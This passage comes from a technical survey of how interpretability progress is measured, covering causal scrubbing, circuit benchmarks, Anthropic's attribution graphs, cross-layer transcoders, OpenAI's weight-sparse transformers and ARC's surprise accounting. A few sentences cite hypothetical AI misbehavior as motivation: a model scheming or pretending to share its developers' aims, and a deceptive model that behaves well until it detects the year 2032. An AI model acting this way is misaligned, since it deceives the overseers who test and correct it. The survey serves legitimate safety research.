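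Causal scrubbing can still pass a false hypothesis. If two features always occur together in the data, it can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. Leaving out components that work against the right answer can also inflate the score and hide other omissions.

A few months later, one of the authors commented that they no longer knew how to interpret the percentages. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but the team had lower scores and no way to tell whether "partially correct" was good enough. In a later review of the work, Buck Shlegeris, an author of both Redwood studies, called the metric the most reasonable one by a large margin. He also wished the team had never tried to produce faithful explanations, because he thinks nobody has produced a very faithful one for a non-toy model. He thinks one reason few people adopted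 the method is that it makes their explanations look bad. But another researcher replied that an explanation of a small model doing modular arithmetic had held up quite well under the method.

### Benchmarks for finding circuits

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by using models whose circuits they already know. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so the program's author knows exactly how the model works. But even then the right circuit depends on the ablation. Miller and colleagues examined a compiled model that calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries each character's position, which is the same for every input. Setting this connection to zero breaks the model, but resampling it changes nothing. Earlier work counted it as part of the true circuit but tested search methods based on resampling, so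 the methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used resampling to define the true circuit too, all three methods found it perfectly.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a shared benchmark for trained models. Its tasks are identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and school science questions. The four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The benchmark pairs each input with a fixed alternative for resampling, so it tests every entry with the same ablation, and it scores entries on private test data.

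The benchmark also avoids judging a method by one circuit of a convenient size. Each method supplies circuits containing from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections. One score, the circuit-model distance, averages how far their faithfulness is from 100% across the whole range of sizes, so 0 is best. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report results from a competition on the benchmark. For Llama 3.1, they look like this:

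| Task | Random choice of connections | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Colors of objects | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Easy science questions | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Hard science questions | 0.74 | 0.18 |

The methods clearly beat chance, and they do worse on the more realistic tasks. However, the average weights all circuit sizes equally, so half of the score depends on circuits with more than half of the model's connections. A method that recovered nothing with 1% of the connections and everything with 2% would score about 0.014. To someone hoping to read the circuit, the difference between 1% and 2% might matter more than anything in the table.

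Three teams entered the circuit track and improved this score only slightly. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, the best result went from 0.03 to 0.02. One entry that scored 0.02 there scored 0.57 on the same task in another small model. The benchmark's other score, the circuit performance ratio, averages faithfulness itself, and higher values count as better, without limit. The best entry reached 2.43 on GPT-2 small, so its circuits favored the right name more than twice as strongly as the model did, on average. This ratio helps locate components that improve performance, but it would be a poor measure of how well a circuit explains the model.

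The benchmark also includes a model trained to identify indirect objects using a known circuit, an idea taken from the earlier InterpBench. The score is the chance that a method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. The best method scored 0.81, and random choice scored 0.44. One method with a nearly perfect distance of 0.03 on GPT-2 small scored only 0.71 on the known circuit, while another with a much worse distance of 0.29 scored 0.78. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that a method can be better at reproducing a behavior and still be worse at finding the right connections. It also leaves open the possibility that different circuits fit equally well.

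Mueller and colleagues take the clear differences between methods as evidence of real progress in the field. Their results were less encouraging for sparse autoencoders, whose features did no better than the model's neurons in a separate track on locating particular concepts.

### Spare parts and missing parts

Completeness is hard to measure because models often have more than one way to do something. When either of two components is enough to produce an answer, they form an OR gate. Ablating one leaves the answer unchanged, so a search for a small, faithful circuit will drop it. In an AND gate, the answer needs both components, so ablating either one destroys it.

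*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examines how the usual search methods handle AND and OR gates. Most methods start from a normal run and corrupt one connection at a time, which finds all of an AND gate but can miss parts of an OR gate. Starting from a corrupted run and restoring one connection at a time finds all of an OR gate but can miss parts of an AND gate. Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches and compare the results. Connections found only by corrupting belong to AND gates, those found only by restoring belong to OR gates, and those found by both make separate contributions that add up. This sorting works only if the two searches return circuits of similar size, and it treats each component as either on or off.

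Researchers can also test completeness without checking millions of subsets, by removing the whole circuit from the model and seeing whether the behavior collapses. But removing one part of an AND gate is enough to break it, so a circuit can pass this test while missing the other parts.

Models can also compensate for damage, which researchers call self-repair. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the behavior to disappear. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the team called the eight most influential of these backup name movers. Beforehand, only four of the eight had closely resembled name movers, and two had tended to copy the wrong name. The team suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, had made the model robust to such losses, but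 they did not test this.

Because of self-repair, a small effect under ablation is weak evidence that a component does little in a normal run. Self-repair also makes the circuit's boundary partly a matter of choice. A circuit without the backup heads may describe the normal run well but respond differently from the model when researchers damage parts of both. Including the backup heads adds components that normally contribute little. There is evidence that published circuits include unnecessary connections as well as omit important ones. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* found that removing 20% of the connections from two circuits hardly affected how well they approximated the model.

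### One behavior or all of them

If researchers agreed on an ablation method and a completeness test, and a circuit then scored 95%, they would have explained 95% of one behavior on one set of inputs. To say what share of the whole model they had explained, they would also need a list of its behaviors and a way to weight them, and nobody has either. Adding up published circuits wouldn't work, since circuits can share components. Published circuits are also a biased sample that would make progress look greater than it is. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* chose the indirect-object task in 2026 partly because its answer is a single token and earlier studies provided a comparison. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues concentrates on tasks that a model already does well.

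One alternative is to explain a component's effect on all text, not just on one task. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, researchers who disagree about the answer discuss the best example they knew of, a head in GPT-2 small that stops the model from repeating certain earlier words. Restricting the head to this role kept 77% of its benefit on ordinary text, and a more specific account kept 30–40%. These figures cover only one of the model's 144 heads.

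The participants also argued about how high a score for an entire model would need to be. One put the threshold at about 99%. By the speaker's rough calculation, which they had not double-checked, an explanation that lost more than 2% of GPT-4's performance would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5, and might leave out the abilities that make GPT-4 a safety concern. Gao and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they converted their GPT-4 dictionary's score into training compute.

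Another participant doubted that useful explanations need to get close to 99%. Models may consist largely of dull rules of thumb that interact in messy ways, and any ablation disturbs them a little, so the test itself could cause some of the shortfall. The important differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may also be concentrated in a few places, which researchers could study directly. This hope is reasonable, but a percentage for the whole model would not show whether researchers had picked the right places.

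## Attribution graphs: the error left over and the prompts explained

An attribution graph represents a model's computation on a single prompt as features and the influences between them. Researchers can then measure how much of the influence on an answer passes through features that a person might be able to interpret, and how often they learn anything from a graph.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the current version of the method in *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025). They developed it on 18L, an 18-layer research model, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

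### From a model to a graph

The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP. In the cross-layer version, a feature still reads at one layer, but it can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

ŷ(ℓ) = sum over all layers ℓ′ ≤ ℓ of D(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′)

Here a(ℓ′) lists the strengths of the features at layer ℓ′, D(ℓ′→ℓ) holds the directions those features write at layer ℓ, and ŷ(ℓ) is the prediction for that layer's MLP. Training balances error against sparsity, as it does for a sparse autoencoder, but sums both over all layers.

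Cross-layer transcoders have this design because models often strengthen the same concept over several layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary transcoders contained a seven-step path made up only of "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features in layer 1.

Once they have a transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues build a graph in four steps:

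1. They replace every MLP with the transcoder's predictions and leave attention alone. The result is the replacement model. Each layer now gets slightly wrong inputs from the layers before it, so errors build up.
2. They pick one prompt and hold two things fixed at the values they had in the original model: the attention patterns, which set how much each position draws on earlier positions, and the numbers that the model's normalization steps divide by. They also measure the transcoder's error at each layer and position and add it back as a constant. This is the local replacement model.
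3. They compute the edges. With attention and normalization fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold for becoming active. One feature's direct influence on another is its strength multiplied by a fixed weight, and the influences arriving at a feature add up to its total input.
4. They prune the graph, because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

The nodes of an attribution graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the likely output tokens, and error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Error nodes influence other nodes but have no inputs in the graph, so a researcher can't trace an answer back past them.

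In one example, 18L completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for saying that word's first letter in the right place. These features feed a feature for saying "DAG".

The local replacement model always gives exactly the original model's output on its prompt, but only because the second step adds the errors back. A transcoder with no features would match just as well, since the error nodes would carry every MLP's output. The exact match means that the influences in the graph add up correctly, but it is not evidence that the original model used the same mechanism.

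### Two scores for the error left over

The first replacement model, without the added errors, is a harder test. With the largest 18L transcoder, which had 10 million features, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where 18L predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. This filter removes easy tokens, on which the replacement model would probably do better, and tokens 18L got wrong, so the 50% doesn't describe ordinary text. It also may not carry over to Haiku, because the reconstruction error was about 11.5% for 18L but 21.7% for Haiku, even with 30 million features.

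Ameisen and colleagues use two scores for individual graphs, both of which give partial credit. Both use the absolute values of the edge weights, scaled so that the weights into each node sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its scaled edge weights.

- The replacement score is the total strength of all paths from the prompt to the output that pass through no error node.
- The completeness score takes the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes and averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.

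Suppose a graph has one feature and one output. The output gets 0.9 of its input from the feature and 0.1 from error. The feature gets 0.7 from the prompt and 0.3 from error. Only one path runs from the prompt to the output without touching error, so the replacement score is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and the feature has a weight of 0.9, its influence on the output:

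completeness = (1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.9) = 0.81

The gap between the completeness and replacement scores widens with longer paths because small errors compound. If an answer takes five steps and each node gets 0.9 of its input from the step before, completeness is 0.90, but the replacement score is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, which leaves 41% of the answer untraceable.

So a method can also raise its replacement score by shortening paths, without becoming more accurate at each step. For Ameisen and colleagues' example prompt about telephone interviews with patent examiners, the graph from ordinary transcoders had a completeness of 0.78 and a replacement score of 0.37. The cross-layer graph had nearly the same completeness, 0.80, but a replacement score of 0.61. Path length could account for most of that difference, since 0.78 compounded over four steps is 0.37 and 0.80 over two steps is 0.64.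 On a different prompt, paths averaged 3.7 steps with ordinary transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) note in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that a graph that includes all of a model's own neurons gets a perfect replacement score of 1.0, because it leaves no error. To be useful, the score therefore needs a limit on the number of active features, as reconstruction error does. Ameisen and colleagues use both scores to compare versions of the method and to flag prompts it handles badly, not as targets to optimize for their own sake.

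Pruning adds a further loss. With the default settings, it typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the share of behavior explained by 20%. Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as error and show the cost for one acronym prompt:

| Share of influence that pruning aims to keep | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
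| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Ameisen and colleagues chose the default by hand, as a compromise between keeping important paths and keeping the graph readable. The diagrams in their case studies are smaller still. The researchers deliberately don't score how much of the behavior these diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that recognize a math problem.

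To draw the diagrams, they also group features with similar roles and label the groups, mostly by hand. This is easy to get wrong, and neither score measures whether the groups and labels are accurate. When the team collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all of them, so a box labeled "say 'during'" would stand for a collection of narrower features. In arithmetic, they could check a feature on every possible two-digit sum, and they found that they had mislabeled many features when they relied on ordinary text examples.

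### Testing whether the mechanisms match

Ameisen and colleagues call a graph mechanistically faithful if the original model uses the mechanism in the graph. They test this by changing features in the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph's predictions.

Their graph for "36+59=" in Haiku has separate pathways for the last digit of the sum and for its approximate size. They suppressed the features for a number ending in 6 by setting them to the negative of their usual strength. The last-digit pathway weakened, the size pathway mostly survived, and the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The test supports the claim that there are two pathways, but the graph didn't reliably predict the answer. The last digit of 98 matches that of 9 + 9, but when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2.

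These case-study tests are fairly lenient in other ways. The researchers usually change whole groups of features and check only whether the effects go in the right direction. They often try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. Switching a feature off often isn't enough to change the output, so they have to push it well below zero. Because they freeze attention during the test as well, a feature's direct effect on the next one is nearly guaranteed to match the graph, so the real test is whether the effects further along match.

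In a broader test on 20 prompts, the team ablated every feature in the graph and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph had all the effects in the right order. This is decent evidence that strong connections in a graph usually correspond to something in the model.

The strictest test is to make the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, then compare the resulting changes inside each. One layer later, these pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Agreement got much worse over further layers, especially on the size of the changes. Larger transcoders had lower reconstruction error and better graph scores but did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, so tracking only the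 graph scores would have missed the decline on this measure of faithfulness. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization causes much of the disagreement about size.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Attention selects which earlier positions to draw on, then moves information from them. The method freezes the attention pattern, so it can trace the information that moved but cannot explain why the model attended to those positions.

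Attribution graphs don't show why the model attended to a particular earlier word, and sometimes that is the main thing to explain. Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows the earlier "Sally" leading to the output "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. Researchers had already explained this kind of copying in small models through induction heads, so Ameisen and colleagues admit that the new method might be a step backward here.

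In another example, Haiku is asked to pick the year World War II ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865. It answers "B", and the graph traces this to features active just after the letter B in the list of options. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. On further investigation, the team found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that they mattered, but the team could only guess at how they affect attention.

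Neither graph score penalizes this omission. Error nodes represent the transcoder's errors in reconstructing MLP outputs, while influence that passes through frozen attention counts as explained. A graph can therefore score well even if it leaves out the most important part of the computation.

Tracing attention is harder because an attention pattern depends on pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position attended to. With a few hundred active features at each position, there are tens of thousands of pairs. Explaining one head at a time could also mislead, because several heads may act together. Ameisen and colleagues consider tracing attention one of the most important directions for further work.

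### The share of prompts explained

The graph scores measure how much of one answer researchers can trace. A more ambitious target would be the share of prompts on which a graph explains what the model did. In their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers gave a rough estimate that their graphs provided satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The researchers made this judgment themselves and acknowledged that it was difficult to quantify. The figure covers only prompts they had tried, so it isn't a success rate for ordinary use of the model. The case studies they published are successes. As a target, "a quarter of prompts" is a number, but it lacks a fixed set of cases and an independent judge. It would be stronger if researchers sampled the prompts in advance and asked people outside the team to predict the model's behavior from the graphs.

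Some of the failures come from error nodes rather than attention. In one test, Haiku refused a scrambled request for a program that steals passwords. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had set off the refusal. They think the transcoder did badly because the text was so unlike its training data. This is a serious weakness for safety work, since people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write strange prompts on purpose.

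A graph can also leave out inactive features that matter to the explanation. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for well-known people suppress them. To explain why the model makes up facts, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph includes only active features by default. The team got around this by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". This works when a researcher already suspects which features are missing. Otherwise, they would have to search tens of millions of inactive features.

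### Replications and newer scores

Researchers outside Anthropic have since trained their own transcoders on open models. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies the method to GPT-2 small on a task with a known explanation. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Hanna and colleagues had found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and checked whether it would lead to the same explanation. The transcoder reached 59% token accuracy with 79 active features per token.

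Goodfire's replication partly succeeded. It found features that promote large numbers, without the laborious experiments of the original study. But the most influential feature hardly depended on the starting year, and would promote 62 as the end year even for a war that began in 1790. Another contributed only when the starting year was 1711. A third ranked 14th of 137 in influence even though it promoted small numbers, which is wrong for the task. Goodfire chose the features from one prompt and measured each in isolation, and either choice could explain some of these unexpected results. The replication therefore confirms that the method finds relevant features, but it is weaker evidence that those features reveal the known mechanism.

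Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, tried to improve the transcoder itself. They worked with Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. The usual TopK rule would keep a fixed number of features active in each layer. Zhuo and colleagues instead set one budget of 360 per token for the whole model and let training decide which layers use it. The middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, got up to 14 features each, and the last layer got fewer than one on average. They compared this with three alternatives, including BatchTopK, which shares a budget across all the tokens in a training batch:

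| Design | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The new design scored best on every measure, but the gains are modest, and completeness barely differs between designs. The new design's scores, 0.617 and 0.902, are close to those of the five-step chain with 10% error at each step, so more than a third of the influence on a typical answer still comes from error nodes.

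JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction by a clear margin but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high score to its larger number of active features, which gave influence more paths that avoid error nodes. If they are right, comparing replacement scores across different levels of sparsity is as misleading as comparing reconstruction errors across them.

The scores are averages over 100 prompts, which Zhuo and colleagues filtered following Ameisen and colleagues. The model had to predict the next token correctly but with less than about 82% confidence, and the token had to be rare and not appear earlier in the prompt. Excluding tokens that appear earlier helps avoid trivial predictions, but it also removes cases like "Aunt Sally", in which the model copies an earlier word and frozen attention hides the explanation.

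Shabalin and Piotrowski found a sharper difference between how well a method reconstructs a model's internals and how well it reproduces the model's behavior. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP, set the rest to zero, and trained a simple linear correction for the output. On Gemma 3 4B, this method matched the original model's next-token probabilities more closely than transcoders did, although it left far more of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. They saw the same pattern in other models and concluded that some of what transcoders learn to reproduce doesn't matter for behavior.

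However, at practical levels of sparsity, graphs built from neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs built from the Gemma Scope transcoders. Imitating the outputs well is therefore different from scoring well on the graph, though both are called "replacement".

Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined 13 open transcoders and found that many of their features each closely match a single neuron. In late layers, these features typically account for about half or more of all feature activity. They respond to small changes in the input much as the real MLP does, while the other features match it poorly.

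The other features also tend to change from one training run to the next. In a dictionary of about a million features, only 22,000 had a close match in a second run with a different random start, and these made up 14% of feature activity. Two teams could therefore produce rather different graphs of the same answer, both with good scores. The neuron-like features give some reason for confidence in the late parts of a graph, but they are much rarer in early layers.

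### Are cross-layer transcoders rewarded for skipping steps?

Critics of cross-layer transcoders argue that the training objective encourages the transcoders to skip steps that the original model takes. Their argument starts with the sparsity penalty. Ameisen and colleagues base each feature's penalty on the length of all its output vectors joined into one. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. Four separate features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 4. The single feature therefore receives at most half the penalty of the four. Under a TopK rule its advantage is larger, because it takes up one of the K places for active features and the separate features take up four.

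The designers wanted this when four layers strengthen the same concept. But the transcoder can also use fewer features when a later layer does something new with an earlier layer's result. If feature A produces B, and B produces C, the transcoder can often predict C directly from A. The graph then shows A leading to C without B.

The critics demonstrated this on a two-layer network whose weights they set by hand. It takes four binary inputs and checks whether the first two differ and the last two differ. The first layer makes the comparisons, and the second combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features, because it had learned a lookup table for the 16 possible inputs. Ordinary transcoders kept the second layer's step of combining the results.

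Their evidence from real models is less direct. In Gemma 2 2B, cross-layer graphs attributed nearly all the influence on the output to features in the first two layers, while graphs from ordinary transcoders spread it evenly. The two kinds of graph also differed on how the model recites a well-known software license. The cross-layer graph suggested pure memorization, while the ordinary graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Steering these features changed "sell" to "selling" in the license and pushed the model toward similar forms, such as "publishing" and "printing", in a made-up license. The verb features therefore affect the model, but the critics found no counterpart to them in the cross-layer graph.

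One reply is that a shortcut is harmless as long as it predicts the model's behavior correctly, including on unfamiliar inputs. The toy network had only 16 inputs, and the critics hadn't shown that the two accounts disagree on any others. The critics answered that two procedures can give the same results everywhere and still work differently, as two methods of multiplication do. The difference matters when the goal is to learn whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or memorized it. The critics also concede that nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma, so the ordinary transcoders might be showing intermediate steps that don't occur in the model.

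Ameisen and colleagues had acknowledged the risk from the start. In the Copenhagen example, the ordinary transcoder graph showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers, and the cross-layer graph hid this. They accept the tradeoff partly because one missing feature in a long chain can cut off everything before it. Ordinary transcoders also had no clear advantage in their perturbation tests. Ordinary and cross-layer transcoders predicted the direction of changes about equally well. Ordinary transcoders had smaller errors one layer after the change, but their errors then grew slightly faster.

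The replacement score is higher for shorter paths whether or not the model takes them, so it can't settle the dispute. A better test is to block the earlier layer's output from reaching the later layer in the original model. The behavior should persist if the two layers only strengthen the same concept, and fail if the later layer depends on the earlier one's result. The critics also suggested applying the penalty to each layer's output vector separately, which would remove the reduction in the current penalty. They hadn't trained a transcoder this way, and a researcher who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were spread across the layers.

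## Progress as full understanding under strict tests

Attribution graphs let researchers study commercial models, but error nodes and frozen attention leave parts of the answer unexplained. Leo Gao regards this as giving up some rigor to work at scale. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he argues for keeping the rigor, starting with much smaller models, and trying to understand them completely. He was partly responding to researchers who, like the DeepMind team, had moved to more practical goals.

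One of his two reasons for wanting full understanding is that different explanations can predict the same outward behavior, for example when a model might be scheming, or only pretending to share its developers' aims. He compares this to debugging, where a programmer who prints a few values learns a little from each run, but a proper debugger can expose many wrong assumptions at once.

Gao's other reason is that AGI will probably be very different from current models. People who fix a program by changing settings until it works can't tell when it will break again, and he thinks the same is true of safety methods that work for unknown reasons. If researchers know why a method works, it is more likely to keep working on future systems, or at least they are more likely to have some warning before it fails. This is a good argument for understanding safety methods, though it doesn't show how much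 of what researchers learn about today's models will still apply.

### Two tests and a score of zero

Gao thinks ambitious interpretability has good feedback loops because researchers can measure progress and are still far from the top of the scale. He bases this on two kinds of test.

In one test, researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active, use it to simulate the feature's activations, and substitute these for the real ones. The model should perform as well as before. This is much stricter than ordinary automated scoring, which checks the explanation's predictions on a selection of texts. For example, a feature might be active on "don't stop" and "can't stop", while its explanation covers every use of "stop". In Gao's test, the simulated feature would also be active on "bus stop" and "stop sign", and the model's predictions could get worse. The explanation also has to predict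 how strongly the feature is active, if the model uses that information.

The other test is for circuits and uses causal scrubbing or a successor to it. Researchers swap activity between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent, and the model's performance should again stay the same.

According to Gao, every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest metrics that researchers can think of. He doesn't say which metrics these are. He sees the zeros as evidence that the field has not run out of things to measure. But researchers can't use a test to compare methods that all score zero on it, so he wants them to improve on weaker metrics first and move to stronger ones as their methods allow. He expects them to find and replace flawed metrics along the way.

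Gao thinks researchers have little incentive to be strict, because a new circuit that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than an old one that passed a lenient test. He proposes that the field value rigor more. His plan also depends on gains on a weak metric leading to gains on a stronger one, which doesn't always happen. For example, the smaller indirect-object circuit matched the model's score more closely than the full circuit did but failed easier completeness tests.

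### Training models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the model itself easier to understand. In an ordinary, or dense, model, each neuron connects to thousands of others. The team trained models in which most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections and there is less room to spread a concept over many neurons.

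They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually reduced the share they kept, down to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks that each require a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. The circuits consist of individual neurons and single channels, which are much smaller than attention heads. The team measured interpretability by the number of connections in the circuit, averaged over the tasks.

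The algorithm fixes everything outside the circuit at its average over the whole pretraining distribution. This is stricter than the test of the indirect-object circuit, which used averages over similar sentences and so gave the circuit some information about the task.

Circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task loss in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit from the sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

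The circuit for closing quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. That value determines the closing mark.

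The circuit for closing nested lists provides stronger evidence, because the team used it to predict mistakes. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. In a long nested list, this average should fall, and the model should write one bracket where two are needed. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An explanation that predicts behavior on new kinds of input meets the most demanding of the six levels Shi and colleagues describe.

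However, these are favorable cases. The team picked three tasks that looked simple and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI's summary for a general audience, calls the project "a very ambitious bet" and says that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

Gao and colleagues estimate that the sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists compute requirements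 and scale as the method's main problems.

The team doesn't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. One alternative is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In an early experiment, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

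### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on small models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, which looked understandable. But Drori found several signs that the circuits did not show what the models were doing.

One test used the nonsense task of continuing a sentence with "when" if it mentioned a woman and "is" if it mentioned a man. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "she" and "he", took about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed a larger circuit, but 30 nodes is still very few for a task the model had never learned.

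Another test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". In all the sentences used for the search, the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the answer right by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. The full model still scored 81% when both names had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the opposite of the second person's gender. Many of the circuits did rely on it, and they almost always got these sentences wrong.

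Drori set the excluded nodes to zero instead of their averages because this gave smaller circuits. Using averages might have given more faithful but larger circuits, with around 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. Drori blames the search algorithm, not sparse training, and concludes that researchers shouldn't judge methods only by circuit size and task loss.

With many nodes to choose from, a search can find a set whose removal happens to push the model toward the desired answer. A commenter suggested a stricter test, in which a second algorithm searches for a subset of the excluded nodes whose ablation makes the circuit fail. A faithful circuit should work whichever excluded nodes are ablated. The second algorithm needs some limits, though, because it can also break good circuits by exploiting noise.

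Both studies start from tasks that researchers chose, so neither shows how much of a whole model is understandable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) sampled individual nonzero weights from the MLP layers. They set each weight to zero, found the places in ordinary text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. For one weight, they were the words "import" and "from" in Python code.

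Restoring the weight only where a rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else had to undo no more than 25%. The rule also couldn't apply to more than half of the text, and it had to hold up reliably across ten new samples.

| Model | Sampled nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, trained on stories | 9.6% |
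| Drori's dense model, trained on stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text | 0.4% |

The large gap between sparse and dense models persisted when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim varied the threshold and the language model that wrote the rules. The absolute percentages are less certain. The rules can only refer to nearby tokens, so a weight that responds to meaning would count as unexplained. But the rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it does, so even 100% would not mean full understanding.

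### Estimating behavior without running the model

Gao's tests compare a model's performance before and after researchers replace parts of it with an explanation. ARC instead wants an explanation to yield an estimate of the model's performance from its weights, without running the model on examples. ARC calls this a mechanistic estimate.

The more practical way is to compare the estimate with random sampling, given the same amount of compute. Sampling means running the model on random inputs and counting how often it is right. It is hard to beat, because for a model that is right about 95% of the time, 10,000 samples typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC conjectures that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well if it is given suitable advice about the model's structure.

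Beating sampling matters because some failures are too rare for sampling to find. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. A developer could run any number of tests without seeing the failure, but it might be very common when the model is used in 2032.

The other way to judge an estimate is surprise accounting, which ARC uses to define full understanding:

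total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

ARC measures both parts in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin flip. The first part counts the unexplained facts about the model that the explanation relies on. The second is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the observed behavior given only the explanation.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* analyzes a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit has eight true-or-false inputs, and its output is true for all 2⁸ = 256 input combinations. Without an explanation, each output carries one bit of surprise, like a coin flip, for a total of 256 bits.

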